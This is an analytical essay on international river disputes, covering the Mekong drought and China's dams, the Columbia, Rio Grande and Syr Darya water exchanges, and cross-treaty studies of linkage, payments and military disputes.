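The satellite data were biased. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and the Mekong River Commission noticed that an implausible amount of water appeared to be missing, eventually more than all of China's reservoirs could hold. Eyes on Earth traced the problem to satellites whose morning passes had drifted earlier over the years, switched to afternoon readings, and published a correction in 2021. In the corrected model, the extra water released in the dry season roughly equals the water held back in the wet season, so the dams mostly move water from one season to another. The Stimson Center says the finding about 2019 still holds after the correction.

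China rejected the study from the start. Its embassy in Bangkok told Khaosod English (2020) that low rainfall and high temperatures had caused the drought and that the researchers had ignored rainfall. Tian and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and a Chinese state research institute, published a fuller reply that July. They reported that 680 millimetres of rain fell on the Chinese part of the basin in 2019, about 25 per cent below average. In their simulation of the river without dams, 2019 still had the lowest annual flow at Stung Treng in Cambodia since at least 2001, about 15 per cent below the 19-year average.

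This is good evidence that weather played a large part, but an annual total does not show what the dams did between July and November. Tian and colleagues accept that the reservoirs reduce wet-season flow but argue that they relieve drought overall, because droughts are more common in the dry season. However, the drought in dispute was most unusual in the wet season. According to a critique published by Aalto University, the study also deals mainly with shortages of rain, while people downstream were more concerned about river levels and their crops.

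In commentary summarised in NARDT's *Understanding the Mekong River's hydrological conditions* (2020), the Commission attributed the drought largely to a monsoon that came late and left early, together with El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings dry weather to the region. It also confirmed that China's dams lower wet-season flows, though the effect fades downstream. Tian and colleagues put the Lancang's share of the annual flow at 64 per cent at Chiang Saen, 40 per cent at Nong Khai in Thailand and 14 per cent at Stung Treng. If the dams held back half of the Lancang's water, the river would lose about a third of its flow at Chiang Saen but only 7 per cent at Stung Treng.

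Most likely, poor rains caused the drought across the basin and the dams made it considerably worse along the Thai-Lao border. Basist himself said that drought outside China was the main cause of the low flows and that the dams exacerbated it, The Quint reported. Researchers still disagree about how much water China received that summer. Settling the question would require records from the dams, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond Water Data Sharing, Mekong-Lancang River Needs Accountable Water Governance* notes that all existing studies rely on incomplete data.

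Politics also affected how people used the evidence. *Reviewing the causes of Mekong drought before and during 2019–20* (Keovilignavong, Nguyen and Hirsch, 2023) argues that governments, campaign groups, news media and think tanks all shaped the competing explanations for the drought. The US government funded the satellite study, and the Chinese team received data from the company that runs the dams. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, and outside criticism led to a correction of the satellite model.

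China's dam operators had a commercial reason to hold back water, even without any hostility towards the lower states. The Stimson Center later concluded that they had released large amounts of water early in 2019 to sell electricity to eastern China at high dry-season prices, and then needed the monsoon to refill the reservoirs. If so, letting more water through in a dry summer would cost them revenue. That loss could be estimated, and the lower states could in principle compensate them for it.

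### Arsenic from Myanmar's mines

A pollution dispute that began in 2025 involves an upstream area that no government fully controls. Thai authorities found arsenic above safe limits in the Kok and Sai rivers, which flow from Myanmar's Shan State into northern Thailand and on to the Mekong. The Commission later found raised arsenic levels in the Mekong itself. Thai officials and campaigners blame gold and rare-earth mines, many of them in territory held by the United Wa State Army, an armed group with close ties to China.

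The Mekong Agreement does not bind Myanmar, whose government could not easily close these mines even if it wanted to. China may have more influence than any party to the agreement, because Chinese companies reportedly run some of the mines and China buys most of Myanmar's rare earths. The Chinese embassy in Bangkok said that Chinese companies abroad must obey local laws. Thailand had not secured an end to the pollution by the start of 2026.

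### Could the lower states offer China trade?

In *The Role of Issue Linkage in Managing Noncooperating Basins*, Pham Do and Dinar (2014) tried to calculate whether trade could bring China into a wider agreement. (This is the economist Ariel Dinar, not Shlomi Dinar, who studied payments in river treaties.) They used a linked game, which adds up what each player gets from two separate negotiations. One player is China, and the other is the four lower states acting together.

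In the water game, China chooses whether to join the Mekong River Commission. The lower states choose between managing their part of the river for their joint benefit and acting individually. The table gives forecasts of the river's annual value in 2030, in billions of dollars, with China's figure first.

| | Lower states coordinate | Lower states act alone |
|---|---|---|
| China joins | 2.75 / 22.06 | 3.76 / 21.05 |
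| China stays out | 2.73 / 22.03 | 2.73 / 20.03 |

If each lower state acts alone, China's membership raises the combined value by $2.05 billion. If they coordinate, it adds only $0.05 billion, so they can get nearly all the benefit by cooperating among themselves. China gains most from joining a weak Commission, and Pham Do and Dinar suggest this may explain why it prefers separate deals with each country.

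The trade game uses forecasts for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which all four lower states belong. If they open their markets, China loses $7.8 billion and they gain $15.4 billion under a narrower arrangement with China. Under a broader arrangement with ASEAN, China loses $12.2 billion and they gain $52.9 billion. China prefers the narrower arrangement because it loses less, although the broader one produces a far larger combined gain.

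Pham Do and Dinar then add the two games together. With the narrower trade arrangement, China ends at −$5.05 billion and the lower states at $37.46 billion, for a total of $32.41 billion. With the broader one, China ends at −$9.25 billion and the lower states at $74.96 billion, for a total of $65.71 billion. China's trade loss is $12.0 billion in the linked game instead of $12.2 billion, but this doesn't affect the argument. China would need a payment of at least $4.2 billion to accept the broader arrangement, and the lower states could pay up to $37.5 billion without being worse off. Splitting the gain evenly would mean a payment of about $21 billion.

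The calculation shows that the lower states could afford to pay China for a better trade deal, but not that trade can change how China runs its dams. China joins the Commission in every outcome of the linked game, and the river is worth the same to each side under both trade arrangements, so the whole extra gain comes from trade. The water game also predicts that China will join without any linkage, but China has not joined. When the lower states coordinate, China's predicted gain from joining is only $20 million a year, so it would stay out if it placed even a slightly higher value on running its dams without consulting anyone.

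Pham Do and Dinar acknowledge that events did not fit their result. China kept building dams, and Laos began Xayaburi over the objections of Cambodia and Vietnam, so the four lower states were not acting as the single player the model assumes. Pham Do and Dinar suggest that the four may first need a linked bargain among themselves. Even then, the payment might be too small to attract China, or China might expect to do better alone. They put China's 2013 economy at about fifteen times the size of the other four combined, so money from them would matter little to it.

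They therefore doubt that the usual issues are enough and propose adding others, such as oil and gas in the Gulf of Thailand and a route to the sea for Yunnan, the landlocked Chinese province through which the Mekong flows. Yunnan's exporters would benefit from the route, and the lower states control the land it would cross. But China has already financed a railway across Laos, which opened in 2021, without accepting any limit on its dams. The lower states could use transit as leverage only if they made it conditional on Chinese concessions over the river, but each also wants the trade and investment that transit brings.

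## Treaties that trade water for something else: the Columbia, the Rio Grande and the Syr Darya

On the Mekong, the lower states had little to offer China in exchange for limits on its dams. Elsewhere, upstream states have accepted limits in return for something they valued. Canada stores water for the United States on the Columbia and receives electricity and money. The United States and Mexico each release water to the other, on different rivers. On the Syr Darya, Kyrgyzstan agreed to release water in summer if its neighbours sent it fuel in winter. The two North American treaties have lasted more than sixty years, while the Syr Darya exchange broke down within about five years.

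### How two disputes can support one deal

A downstream state often has no way to punish its neighbour on the river they share. Folmer, Mouche and Ragland (1993), in *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, modelled issue linkage as a set of connected games and argued that linkage could replace side payments in money.

Suppose two states, North and South, share two rivers. North is upstream on river A, and South is upstream on river B. On each river, the upstream state loses 2 a year by releasing water, and the downstream state gains 5. On either river alone, the upstream state would get nothing in return, so it keeps the water. If one deal covers both rivers and both states release water, each gains 5 and loses 2, a net gain of 3 a year.

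| | South releases water on river B | South withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| North releases water on river A | 3 / 3 | −2 / 5 |
| North withholds it | 5 / −2 | 0 / 0 |

If both release water, each gains 3 a year. A state that cheats gets 5 that year instead of 3, but if its neighbour then withholds water permanently, the cheating state loses 3 in every later year. If *d* is again the weight a state gives to next year's benefits, a state gains nothing overall by cheating when 3 × *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, which means *d* is at least 0.4. The promise wouldn't hold if the states shared only one of the rivers, because the downstream state would have no water to withhold.

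The two issues also need to be of similar size. If river B's water were worth only 0.5 to North, North would lose 1.5 a year from the combined deal and refuse it. Just and Netanyahu (2000), in *The importance of structure in linking games*, had in mind the water talks between Israelis and Palestinians, where most of the gains from joint projects would go to Israel. They suggest pairing water with an issue that favours the Palestinians just as heavily.

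Just and Netanyahu also show that linkage often adds nothing. If both states want full cooperation and would gain from cooperating on each issue separately, combining the issues does not improve the outcome. Linkage helps when a state must accept a loss on one issue to gain more on another, as the upstream state does on each river in the example. It can also divide the gains more equally when full cooperation would benefit one state far more than the other.

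*Implications of "victim pays" infeasibilities for interconnected games* (Just and Netanyahu, 2004) applies linkage to cases where it is politically unacceptable for the injured state to pay. But linkage is the exception in river treaties. *Can issue linkage help mitigate externalities and enhance cooperation?* (Pham Do, Dinar and McKinney, 2011) cites a count of 145 treaties in which 58 per cent linked water to nothing else, 30 per cent linked it to money, 4 per cent to land and 1 per cent to political concessions.

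### How a quarrel can spread

The threat of retaliation that holds a linked deal together can also make a dispute worse. If a drought stops North from releasing water on river A and South retaliates on river B, cooperation breaks down on both rivers because of a problem on one. Hauer and Runge (1997), in *Trade-Environment Linkages in the Resolution of Transboundary Externalities*, found that linkage can endanger an agreement that would have worked on its own.

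Suppose two states each gain 4 if both open their markets. A state that opens alone loses 2, and a state that keeps its market closed gains nothing. A state will open its market if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too.

Now suppose the states tie trade to cleaning up a shared river. The clean-up is worth 1 to each state if both take part. A state that cleans up alone loses 3, and one that leaves the work to its neighbour gains 2. Under the combined deal, a state that cooperates gets 5 if the other does too and loses 5 if it does not. A state that refuses gets 2 if the other cooperates and 0 if it does not. Each state now needs to be at least 62.5 per cent confident that its neighbour will cooperate before it does so itself. If each is only 50 per cent confident, the combined deal fails, although the states would have opened their markets under a separate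 trade deal.

Just and Netanyahu dispute this conclusion, arguing that full cooperation is about as likely either way. They compare the outcomes that states could reach, whereas Hauer and Runge ask how sure each state must be of the other before it acts. Hauer and Runge's question seems more relevant to governments that distrust each other.

A breakdown can also begin inside one country. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models governments that bargain at home and abroad at the same time. A broken promise to a domestic group can end cooperation with a foreign state, and vice versa. Lohmann identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and foreign bargaining separate.

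### The Columbia: storage for electricity

The Columbia rises in British Columbia and flows through the north-western United States to the Pacific. Melting snow makes it run high in late spring and early summer. In 1948, a flood destroyed Vanport, a city in Oregon with more than 18,000 people. The United States already had large hydroelectric dams on the river, but many of the best remaining places to store water were in Canada.

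Canada and the United States signed the Columbia River Treaty in January 1961, and it took effect in September 1964. Canada built three dams with 15.5 million acre-feet (MAF) of storage and agreed to operate them to reduce floods and increase power generation downstream. In return, it receives half of the calculated increase in power at American plants. The United States also paid $64.4 million for sixty years of flood control, about half the value of the damage that planners expected the storage to prevent. Canada sold its share of the power for the first thirty years to American utilities for $254 million, which helped to pay for the dams.

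As in Dombrowsky's dam examples, the two countries could divide the gains without settling who owned the river.

Engineers have to calculate the extra power rather than measure it, because nobody can observe how the river would run today without the Canadian dams. They use historical river flows to calculate what a specified set of American plants could generate with and without Canadian storage. If the plants could produce 110 units with it and 100 without it, the gain is 10 and Canada receives 5. The engineers do this years in advance, so the two countries do not have to renegotiate after an unexpectedly dry year.

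The formula has become less accurate. American operators now send some water past the turbines to help young salmon reach the sea, so they generate less electricity than the formula assumes. American utilities complain that they give Canada more than half of the real gain. Canada replies that its storage also helps American farms, shipping and fish, for which Canada receives nothing under the formula.

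### Canada's threat and Krutilla's objection

Canada's strongest threat was to divert the Kootenay, a tributary that flows from British Columbia into Montana and Idaho, then returns to Canada and joins the Columbia. Early in its course, the Kootenay passes within about two kilometres of the lake where the Columbia begins. General Andrew McNaughton, who led Canada's side of the commission on boundary waters, wanted to send much of the Kootenay's water into the Columbia before it reached Montana. He also raised the possibility of diverting Columbia water into the Fraser, whose main course lies entirely within Canada.

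The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 strengthened this threat. It let each country divert rivers on its own side of the border, although people harmed downstream could seek damages in the diverting country's courts. American negotiators had wanted that freedom for the United States, in the spirit of the Harmon doctrine, but it now helped Canada. The threat was also easier to believe because Canada could earn money by diverting water to its own power plants. The United States had another reason to agree: it wanted to build the Libby dam on the Kootenay, and the dam's reservoir would extend into Canada.

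Among other objections, the economist John Krutilla argued in a 1967 book on the treaty that the bargain divides the gross gain in half without first subtracting the cost of the dams. If a Canadian dam cost 6 and added 10 to the value of American power, the two countries together would gain 4, but Canada would receive 5 and so lose 1.

The rule can also favour a more expensive dam over a cheaper one. Suppose another Canadian dam costs 4 and adds 10, while an American dam could add the same 10 at a cost of 3. If Canada builds its dam, it gains 1 and the United States gains 5, but the United States would have gained 7 from the American dam. Krutilla argued that the United States had cheaper alternatives at home and gave up some of its possible gain partly for the sake of good relations with Canada. The treaty also credited Canadian storage as if it came before any new American reservoirs. Each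 extra reservoir adds less than the last, so this order raised Canada's payment.

The Columbia bargain was efficient enough to last, but if Krutilla was right, its terms depended partly on the wider relationship between two allies. It would then be weaker evidence than it first appears that countries can reach a deal by trading on the river alone.

### Renegotiating the Columbia treaty

The flood control that the United States had paid for in advance ended in September 2024. Without a new arrangement, the United States would have had to make fuller use of its own reservoirs before asking Canada for help, and then compensate Canada each time it helped.

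In July 2024, Canada and the United States announced an agreement in principle. Canada's share of the calculated power gain would fall by 37 per cent at first and by 50 per cent by 2033. The United States would pay $37.6 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for 3.6 million acre-feet of planned flood storage. Canada would also gain more freedom in how it used its reservoirs. Interim arrangements put some of these terms into effect that autumn, but the new US administration paused the talks in March 2025, before the governments completed a revised treaty.

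The original treaty still protected both sides during the pause. It has no end date, and a state must give ten years' notice to end most of its terms. Neither had given notice when the talks stopped, so those terms last until at least 2035 unless both agree to change them. Both governments therefore face less time pressure than Bangladesh did from the expiry of its own treaty.

The negotiators of the original bargain also left out Indigenous nations. The Grand Coulee dam in Washington had already cut these nations' salmon off from the upper Columbia. Canadian Geographic's *We want to let the salmon know we're still here* describes First Nations in British Columbia that hope to bring the fish back but face difficulties across the border. Returning salmon would need passage at American dams and water, some of which would otherwise generate electricity, so neither government has a reason under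 the power formula to help them.

### The Colorado and the Rio Grande: water for water

The United States is upstream of Mexico on the Colorado. On the Rio Grande, which forms the border between Texas and Mexico, much of the lower river's water comes from Mexican tributaries, especially the Conchos in Chihuahua. Each country can therefore withhold water that the other needs, as in the North and South example. *Linking the Unlinked* (Eskander, Janus and Barbier, 2016) cites a study by Shannon Ragland which found that Mexico agreed to share the Rio Grande if the United States shared the Colorado.

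The treaty the two countries signed in February 1944 covers both rivers:

| Source of the water | State that delivers | Basic duty | In an extraordinary drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | United States | 1.5 MAF every year | It may reduce Mexico's supply in proportion to cuts in American use |
| Six Mexican tributaries of the Rio Grande | Mexico | A third of the flow that reaches the main river, averaging at least 0.35 MAF a year over five years | It may make up a shortfall in the next five years |

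Over five years, the United States owes 7.5 MAF and Mexico owes at least 1.75 MAF. The volumes do not have to match, because the trade depends on how much each country values the water it receives. Timing favours Mexico, which can deliver little for several years and still meet its duty if the final year is wet. The treaty does not define an extraordinary drought, so it is hard to tell whether a late delivery is a breach.

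The salinity dispute began in 1961, when an irrigation district in Arizona started draining very salty groundwater into the river system above Mexico's main intake. The treaty specified how much water Mexico would receive but set no clear standard for its quality. In the 1973 settlement, the United States promised that the water reaching Mexico's main diversion dam would be only slightly saltier than the water at Imperial Dam, the last large American diversion point. The permitted difference is an annual average of 115 parts per million, plus or minus 30.

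The United States finished its expensive desalting plant in 1992 but has hardly used it. Instead, it sends the salty drainage through a separate canal to a wetland in Mexico. Under the settlement, engineers could check US compliance by comparing measurements from two places on the same river.

### Mexico's shortfall and the tariff threats

When its five-year cycle ended on 24 October 2025, Mexico still owed roughly 865,000 of the required 1.75 million acre-feet. Drought and growing water use in northern Mexico had left little to send. Farmers in southern Texas lost irrigation water, and the state's last sugar mill closed in 2024.

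The Mexican government also faced resistance at home. In September 2020, near the end of the previous cycle, farmers in Chihuahua seized the La Boquilla dam to stop it from releasing water for the United States. Mexico met that deadline by transferring water it owned in reservoirs on the border. The dispute with the farmers nearly caused Mexico to breach the treaty, which is close to the connection that Lohmann models. In November 2024, the two countries agreed on more ways for Mexico to deliver the water it owes, including the use of water from other rivers.

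The United States responded without reducing Mexico's treaty supply from the Colorado, though it could have done so. In March 2025, it refused Mexico's request for a special delivery of Colorado water to Tijuana that the treaty did not require. In April, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and sanctions, and Mexico agreed to send more water before the cycle ended.

On 8 December 2025, Trump threatened an additional 5 per cent tariff unless Mexico released 200,000 acre-feet by the end of the month. Four days later, the governments announced that Mexico would release 202,000. In February 2026, they announced a further plan for Mexico to deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet each year and repay its earlier debt. The treaty gives Mexico until October 2030 to make up the shortfall.

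The threats produced quick promises, but the threatened tariff was far out of proportion to the value of the water. The United States imported about $500 billion in goods from Mexico in 2024, so a 5 per cent tariff on all of them would come to about $25 billion a year. Even at $1,000 an acre-foot, well above what most farmers pay, 200,000 acre-feet would be worth $200 million. American buyers would also bear part of the cost of a tariff, but Mexico's quick response suggests that it expected to suffer more.

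Tariffs could not increase rainfall in Chihuahua, so some of the water for faster deliveries had to be taken from Mexican users. The tariffs also extended a water dispute into trade, as Hauer and Runge warned could happen. The treaty's link between the rivers was more limited, and the United States kept supplying Colorado River water throughout the dispute. That supply had fallen slightly since 2022 under drought rules that both countries had accepted and that were due to expire at the end of 2026.

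Smaller exchanges between cities along the US-Mexico border might be easier to manage. Frisvold and Caswell (2000), in *Transboundary water management*, report that 90 per cent of the twelve million people living within 100 kilometres of the border were in paired cities that shared water sources and pollution. American help with a Mexican city's leaking pipes or untreated sewage, for example, could benefit people on both sides without putting all trade between the two countries at risk.

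### The Syr Darya: summer water for winter fuel

The Syr Darya rises in the mountains of Kyrgyzstan and flows through Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan towards the Aral Sea. Its largest reservoir, Toktogul in Kyrgyzstan, can store about 14.5 billion cubic metres (bcm) of usable water. Farmers downstream need that water in summer, mostly for cotton. Kyrgyzstan has little coal or gas of its own, so it wants to release the water in winter to generate electricity for heating.

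Soviet planners in Moscow decided how the republics exchanged water and energy. According to *The Syr Darya River Conflict* (Abbink, Moller and O'Hara, 2005), the Toktogul reservoir released 75 per cent of its annual discharge in the growing season, from April to September, and the downstream republics supplied fuel and electricity in winter. When fuel prices rose after independence, Kyrgyz households switched to electric heating. Toktogul then released more water in winter to generate power, and the growing-season share fell to an average of 45 per cent in the 1990s. The extra winter water froze in canals and sometimes caused floods.

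A deal could benefit everyone because the water was very valuable to cotton growers. Uzbekistan exported $669 million of cotton in 2002, though not all of it came from this basin. Kyrgyzstan's hydropower exports in 2001 were worth about $47 million.

On 17 March 1998, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan signed an agreement on the Syr Darya's water and energy. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan would take equal shares of the surplus electricity that Toktogul generated in summer and compensate Kyrgyzstan with coal, gas, fuel oil, electricity, other goods and services, or money. The agreement treated storing irrigation water as a service that deserved payment, but left the volumes of water, electricity and fuel to yearly agreements.

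In 2000, for instance, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan valued electricity at 3.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and gas at about $54 per thousand cubic metres. At those prices, a billion kilowatt-hours of summer electricity was worth about 617 million cubic metres of gas. Setting prices made the exchange easy to calculate but did not guarantee that the gas would be delivered.

### Why the barter broke down

Kyrgyzstan had to release the water first and wait until winter for its fuel. Abbink and colleagues report that the fuel usually fell short of the agreed quantity and quality. Kyrgyzstan then had to release more water in winter to keep people warm, leaving less for the next summer. Its neighbours could cite those releases as a reason not to trust it. Abbink and colleagues say that all three countries broke their agreements.

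In wet years, farmers needed less water from Toktogul, so the downstream states took less of its summer electricity and sent less fuel in return. Kyrgyzstan still needed as much fuel for the winter. It was in effect insuring its neighbours against drought, but they paid mainly in years when they needed the water.

The 1998 agreement called for guarantees such as credit lines and security deposits but did not specify their size. A deposit large enough to buy a winter's fuel would have protected Kyrgyzstan. If negotiation failed, the states would set up a separate tribunal for each dispute, which was of little use to a country short of fuel in January. The agreement was due to renew automatically every five years, but the exchange depended on the annual agreements, and the states concluded none in 2003 or 2004.

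Abbink and colleagues tested whether these failures came from bad leadership or from the structure of the bargain. Laboratory participants played the three states over several rounds. Their payoffs were based on estimates from the real economies, and nobody could enforce their contracts. They struggled to cooperate, especially when water was scarce. In simpler experiments on trust, people often send money to strangers and get some back, so the result suggests that the Syr Darya exchange was unusually difficult. The real governments had dealt with each other for years, which a laboratory cannot reproduce, but they also failed to cooperate.

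In *Water, Conflict, and Cooperation in Central Asia*, Murthy and Mendikulova (2017) connect the mistrust between governments to local disputes. Farmers in the Ferghana Valley rely on streams and canals that once belonged to a single Soviet system and now cross national borders. A quarrel over a village canal can therefore make a much larger agreement harder to keep.

### When states build instead of bargain

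Uzbekistan responded by planning reservoirs on its own territory to catch Kyrgyzstan's winter releases and save them for summer. These reservoirs would provide about 2.5 bcm of storage in total, roughly a sixth of Toktogul's. In the experiment, extra storage helped mainly in dry years and made cooperation only slightly more likely. Kazakhstan later built a 3 bcm reservoir at Koksaray.

A state can build projects that make it less dependent on its neighbour, but the prospect of trading water for something else can lead it to build too much or too little. Eskander and colleagues model a downstream state that can invest in its own water supply before offering its neighbour something, such as transit, in exchange for river water. In their model, the more water the downstream state has, the less river water it receives and the less it gives in return.

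The earlier two-state example, with ten units of water, illustrates their argument. Suppose the downstream state can build works that add two units to its own supply. With twelve units split equally, the total benefit rises from 75 to 84, so the works are worth building for the two states together if they cost less than 9.

The downstream state's decision to build can depend on who divides the water and when. If a mediator arrived after construction and simply divided the water efficiently, each state would get six units. The downstream state's benefit would rise from 37.5 to 42, a gain of 4.5, so it would refuse to build works that cost 6. The two states together would gain from the works, but half of the benefit would go to the upstream state, which would pay nothing.

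If the states bargain and split the gains evenly, the downstream state has the opposite incentive. Its own two units raise its fallback from 0 to 18, so it can pay less for the river water. Its benefit after payment rises by 13.5, from 12.5 to 26. The joint gain is only 9, and the other 4.5 comes from its neighbour. The downstream state would therefore build works that cost 12, which is more than the two states gain together.

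Eskander and colleagues likewise find that a state bargaining directly may invest either too much or too little. Their model assumes that both sides will honour the deal. On the Syr Darya the two sides often did not, which gave Uzbekistan a better reason to build storage than wanting to lower the price. Because Kyrgyzstan's summer releases were not dependable, some storage that would otherwise have been wasteful was sensible protection.

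### New exchanges since 2025

The states have returned to short-term deals. On 22 November 2025, with Toktogul very low, their energy and water ministers agreed that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan would supply Kyrgyzstan with electricity that winter. In return, Kyrgyzstan would save water and release it in the 2026 growing season. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Trades Electricity for Water in Bid to Mitigate Summer Drought Risks* (2025) describes this as a move from declarations to practical coordination.

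This arrangement reverses the order of the old barter. The downstream states deliver electricity first, and Kyrgyzstan repays them with water months later. Electricity is also easier to check than coal, because meters record it as it crosses the border and its quality is not in dispute. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan now bear the risk that Kyrgyzstan will use the saved water before summer. The three countries agreed on a release schedule in Tashkent on 7 May 2026, according to *Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan Agree on Toktogul Water Releases* (Kwan, 2026).

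Kyrgyzstan is still short of electricity in winter. Azattyk, the Kyrgyz service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that the Toktogul reservoir held 11.3 bcm on 15 October 2026, of which about 5 bcm lies too low to use. Kwan (2026) reported in *Kyrgyzstan's Electricity Limits Drop to 3 kW for Most Homes* that the country tightened its limits on household electricity in early December, to 3 kilowatts at peak hours for most homes. An electric kettle and a small heater can use that much. A government rationing power will find it hard to leave water in a reservoir for farmers abroad.

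Minbaev (2026), in *Central Asia's Old Water Bargain Was Built for Cotton*, argues that the region inherited a bargain designed for another economy. Kambarata-1, a dam planned upstream of Toktogul, could change that bargain. In winter it could release water through its turbines into Toktogul, which could hold that water until summer, so Kyrgyzstan would get winter electricity without sending all the water downstream. The three states plan to own the dam together, and Ziganshina, in *Water-Energy Coordination in the Syr Darya River Basin Countries*, sees it as a possible model of cooperation between states. The dam will cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so the annual exchanges will have to continue for now.

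### Checking, withholding and renewing

The three cases differ in how easily states could check deliveries, what they could withhold, and how often they had to agree on new terms.

| | Columbia | Colorado and Rio Grande | Syr Darya under the 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Joint operating plans, river gauges and electricity meters | A joint commission measures both rivers | Gauges measure water, but fuel varied in quality |
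| What each side can withhold | Canada: storage. United States: power | United States: Colorado water. Mexico: tributary water | Kyrgyzstan: summer water. Its neighbours: winter fuel |
| Renewal | No end date, and ten years' notice to leave | No end date, with Mexico's deliveries counted over five years | New terms every year |

Good measurement helps, but it cannot explain all the differences, because everyone could see that Mexico had fallen behind, and Kyrgyzstan knew when coal had not arrived. The timing of deliveries also mattered. Canada can receive electricity throughout the year while it operates its dams, so neither side has to wait long for the other. Kyrgyzstan waited months for fuel, and Texas farmers can wait up to ten years for water. The supposed trade of a Somali port for Nile water would have had a similar weakness.

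Renegotiating every year probably did the most damage on the Syr Darya, because the terms depended on that year's weather. In a wet year, the downstream states could manage without much water from Toktogul, so they had little reason to pay. In a dry year, Kyrgyzstan could demand more. A fixed annual payment for storage, agreed for ten or twenty years, would have averaged out those changes and paid for Kyrgyzstan's winter fuel even after a rainy summer.

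This comparison cannot isolate the effect of treaty design, because Canada and the United States were rich allies with reliable electricity grids, while the Central Asian states were poor and newly independent. A longer contract would not have given Kyrgyzstan spare fuel to survive a missed delivery, so the country would still have needed a deposit or a stock of coal on its own territory before it could safely release the water.

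## What comparisons across many rivers show about power, payments and mediators

The Columbia and Syr Darya treaties had different designs, but the states that signed them also differed in wealth and trust, so these two cases cannot show which difference mattered. Political scientists and economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing hundreds of treaties. They often treat each pair of states that share a river as one observation a year, and ask what makes the pair more likely to sign a treaty or get into a dispute. This can overstate the amount of evidence, because a treaty among five states appears as ten pairs even though the governments negotiated it only once.

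### Power and the number of states

In 2011, Neda Zawahri and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell published a study of pairs of states that shared a river between 1816 and 2007. They wanted to explain why a river that crosses several countries so often has separate treaties among some of them instead of one treaty for all. They considered how much each state depended on the water, how power was distributed, and the transaction costs, meaning the effort of negotiating an agreement and checking that others keep it. All three helped to explain the pattern, according to Dinar, De Stefano and colleagues (2019), in *Why are there so few basin-wide treaties?*

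Only 13 per cent of basins with three or more states have a treaty that includes every state. The five states of the La Plata basin in South America signed 16 treaties between 1946 and 2007, but only three included all five. Each extra state adds relationships to manage, from one between two states to 55 among the Nile's eleven.

Unequal power seems to matter more when many states negotiate than when two do. *Third party conflict management of transboundary river disputes* (Bobekova, 2015) cites research which found that unequal power made no significant difference to whether two states signed a treaty. For treaties covering a whole basin, Dinar and colleagues found that a dominant state made agreement less likely and that democracies made it more likely. A dominant state may make agreement less likely because it has a greater advantage when it bargains with its neighbours one at a time than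 when they negotiate together. India has dealt separately with Nepal and Bangladesh on the Ganges, and China prefers separate deals on the Mekong.

The weakest part of this study is its measure of transaction costs, which counts past events of conflict and cooperation on each river. Rivers with many such events may be the ones where water matters most. That would explain why treaties on rivers with higher transaction costs covered fewer subjects but were more likely to cover pollution or the division of water, even though these are among the hardest subjects to settle.

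Zawahri, Dinar and Nigatu (2014), in *Governing international freshwater resources*, examined the contents of treaties signed between 1945 and 2007. They distinguished between how much a treaty required states to change their behaviour and how many institutions it created, such as commissions and procedures for settling disputes. Treaties between two states tended to demand more change and create fewer institutions. This makes sense because a state with only one partner easily knows who has cheated and whom to punish. Treaties among many states created more institutions, and some also demanded substantial changes, which Zawahri and colleagues had not expected.

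Their data exclude rivers without a treaty. By their count, 149 of 226 rivers shared by two states had one, so about a third are missing. If those are the rivers where states would have had to give up the most to cooperate, the existing treaties make bargaining between two states look easier than it is.

### Who pays whom

Shlomi Dinar used treaties to test whether geography determines who pays. He expected the downstream state to pay where a river simply crosses a border. He expected no payments and an equal split of costs where the river forms the border and each state can harm the other. He collected 257 agreements and analysed about 95 that committed states to specific actions. The table covers the 38 on rivers that cross a border once.

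| Subject of the treaty | Treaties | Downstream state pays | Upstream state pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing water | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hydropower, floods, shared works and monitoring | 21 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Pollution | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 38 | 25 | 2 | 11 |

The downstream state paid in two-thirds of these treaties, but in fewer than a third of those that divided water. The nine agreements on border rivers also fitted Dinar's prediction. None included a payment between the states. Six provided for joint works and split the cost equally, and the other three only allocated water. In 2000, Syria and Lebanon split the cost of a project on their border river equally but divided the river's water unequally.

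Dinar also expected wealth to change the pattern. A rich upstream state might pay its neighbour, or bear the cost of helping it, because it can afford to and cares more about pollution. He called two states unequal if one had roughly twice the income per person of the other. Three treaties support him. Switzerland, upstream on the Allaine, paid France in 1963. France on the Carol in 1958, and Finland on the Vuoksi in 1989, agreed to act for the downstream state's benefit without being paid. But three treaties are few, and in two other cases a poorer downstream state paid a richer neighbour whose land its own project would damage. The border rivers can't be used to test the idea, because the states in each of the nine agreements had similar incomes.

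The sample is also less varied than it looks. The downstream state paid in 22 of the treaties that did not divide water. Twelve of these come from just three pairs of countries: the United States and Mexico, the United States and Canada, and India and Bhutan. In six of the 22, the downstream state compensated the upstream state for damage from works built downstream, rather than paying it to release water or stop polluting.

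A larger problem is that Dinar could study only signed agreements. If a downstream government refuses to pay and the talks collapse, there is no treaty to count. His figures therefore show how states settle disputes when they reach agreement, but they probably overstate how willing downstream states are to pay.

The pattern fits the Columbia, where the downstream United States paid for storage, and the Talas, a smaller Central Asian river, where downstream Kazakhstan pays towards works in Kyrgyzstan under a 2000 agreement. It does not fit the Indus, where upstream India paid. Wealth cannot explain that payment, since India was not much richer than Pakistan in 1960.

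### Treaty features and military disputes

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, asked whether well-designed treaties keep states from threatening or fighting each other. They studied the signatories of 315 river agreements made since 1950 and looked for four features:

- monitoring, such as collecting and sharing river data, in 47 per cent of treaties
- a procedure for managing disputes, in 35 per cent
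- an international organisation with some authority over the river, in 35 per cent
- a procedure for enforcement, in 7 per cent

The average treaty had 1.25 of these features. For each pair of states in each year, Tir and Stinnett recorded whether a new militarised dispute began, in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. They then estimated how the chance of a dispute changed with the number of features, allowing for trade, alliances, distance, democracy, relative power and the amount of water available to the drier state.

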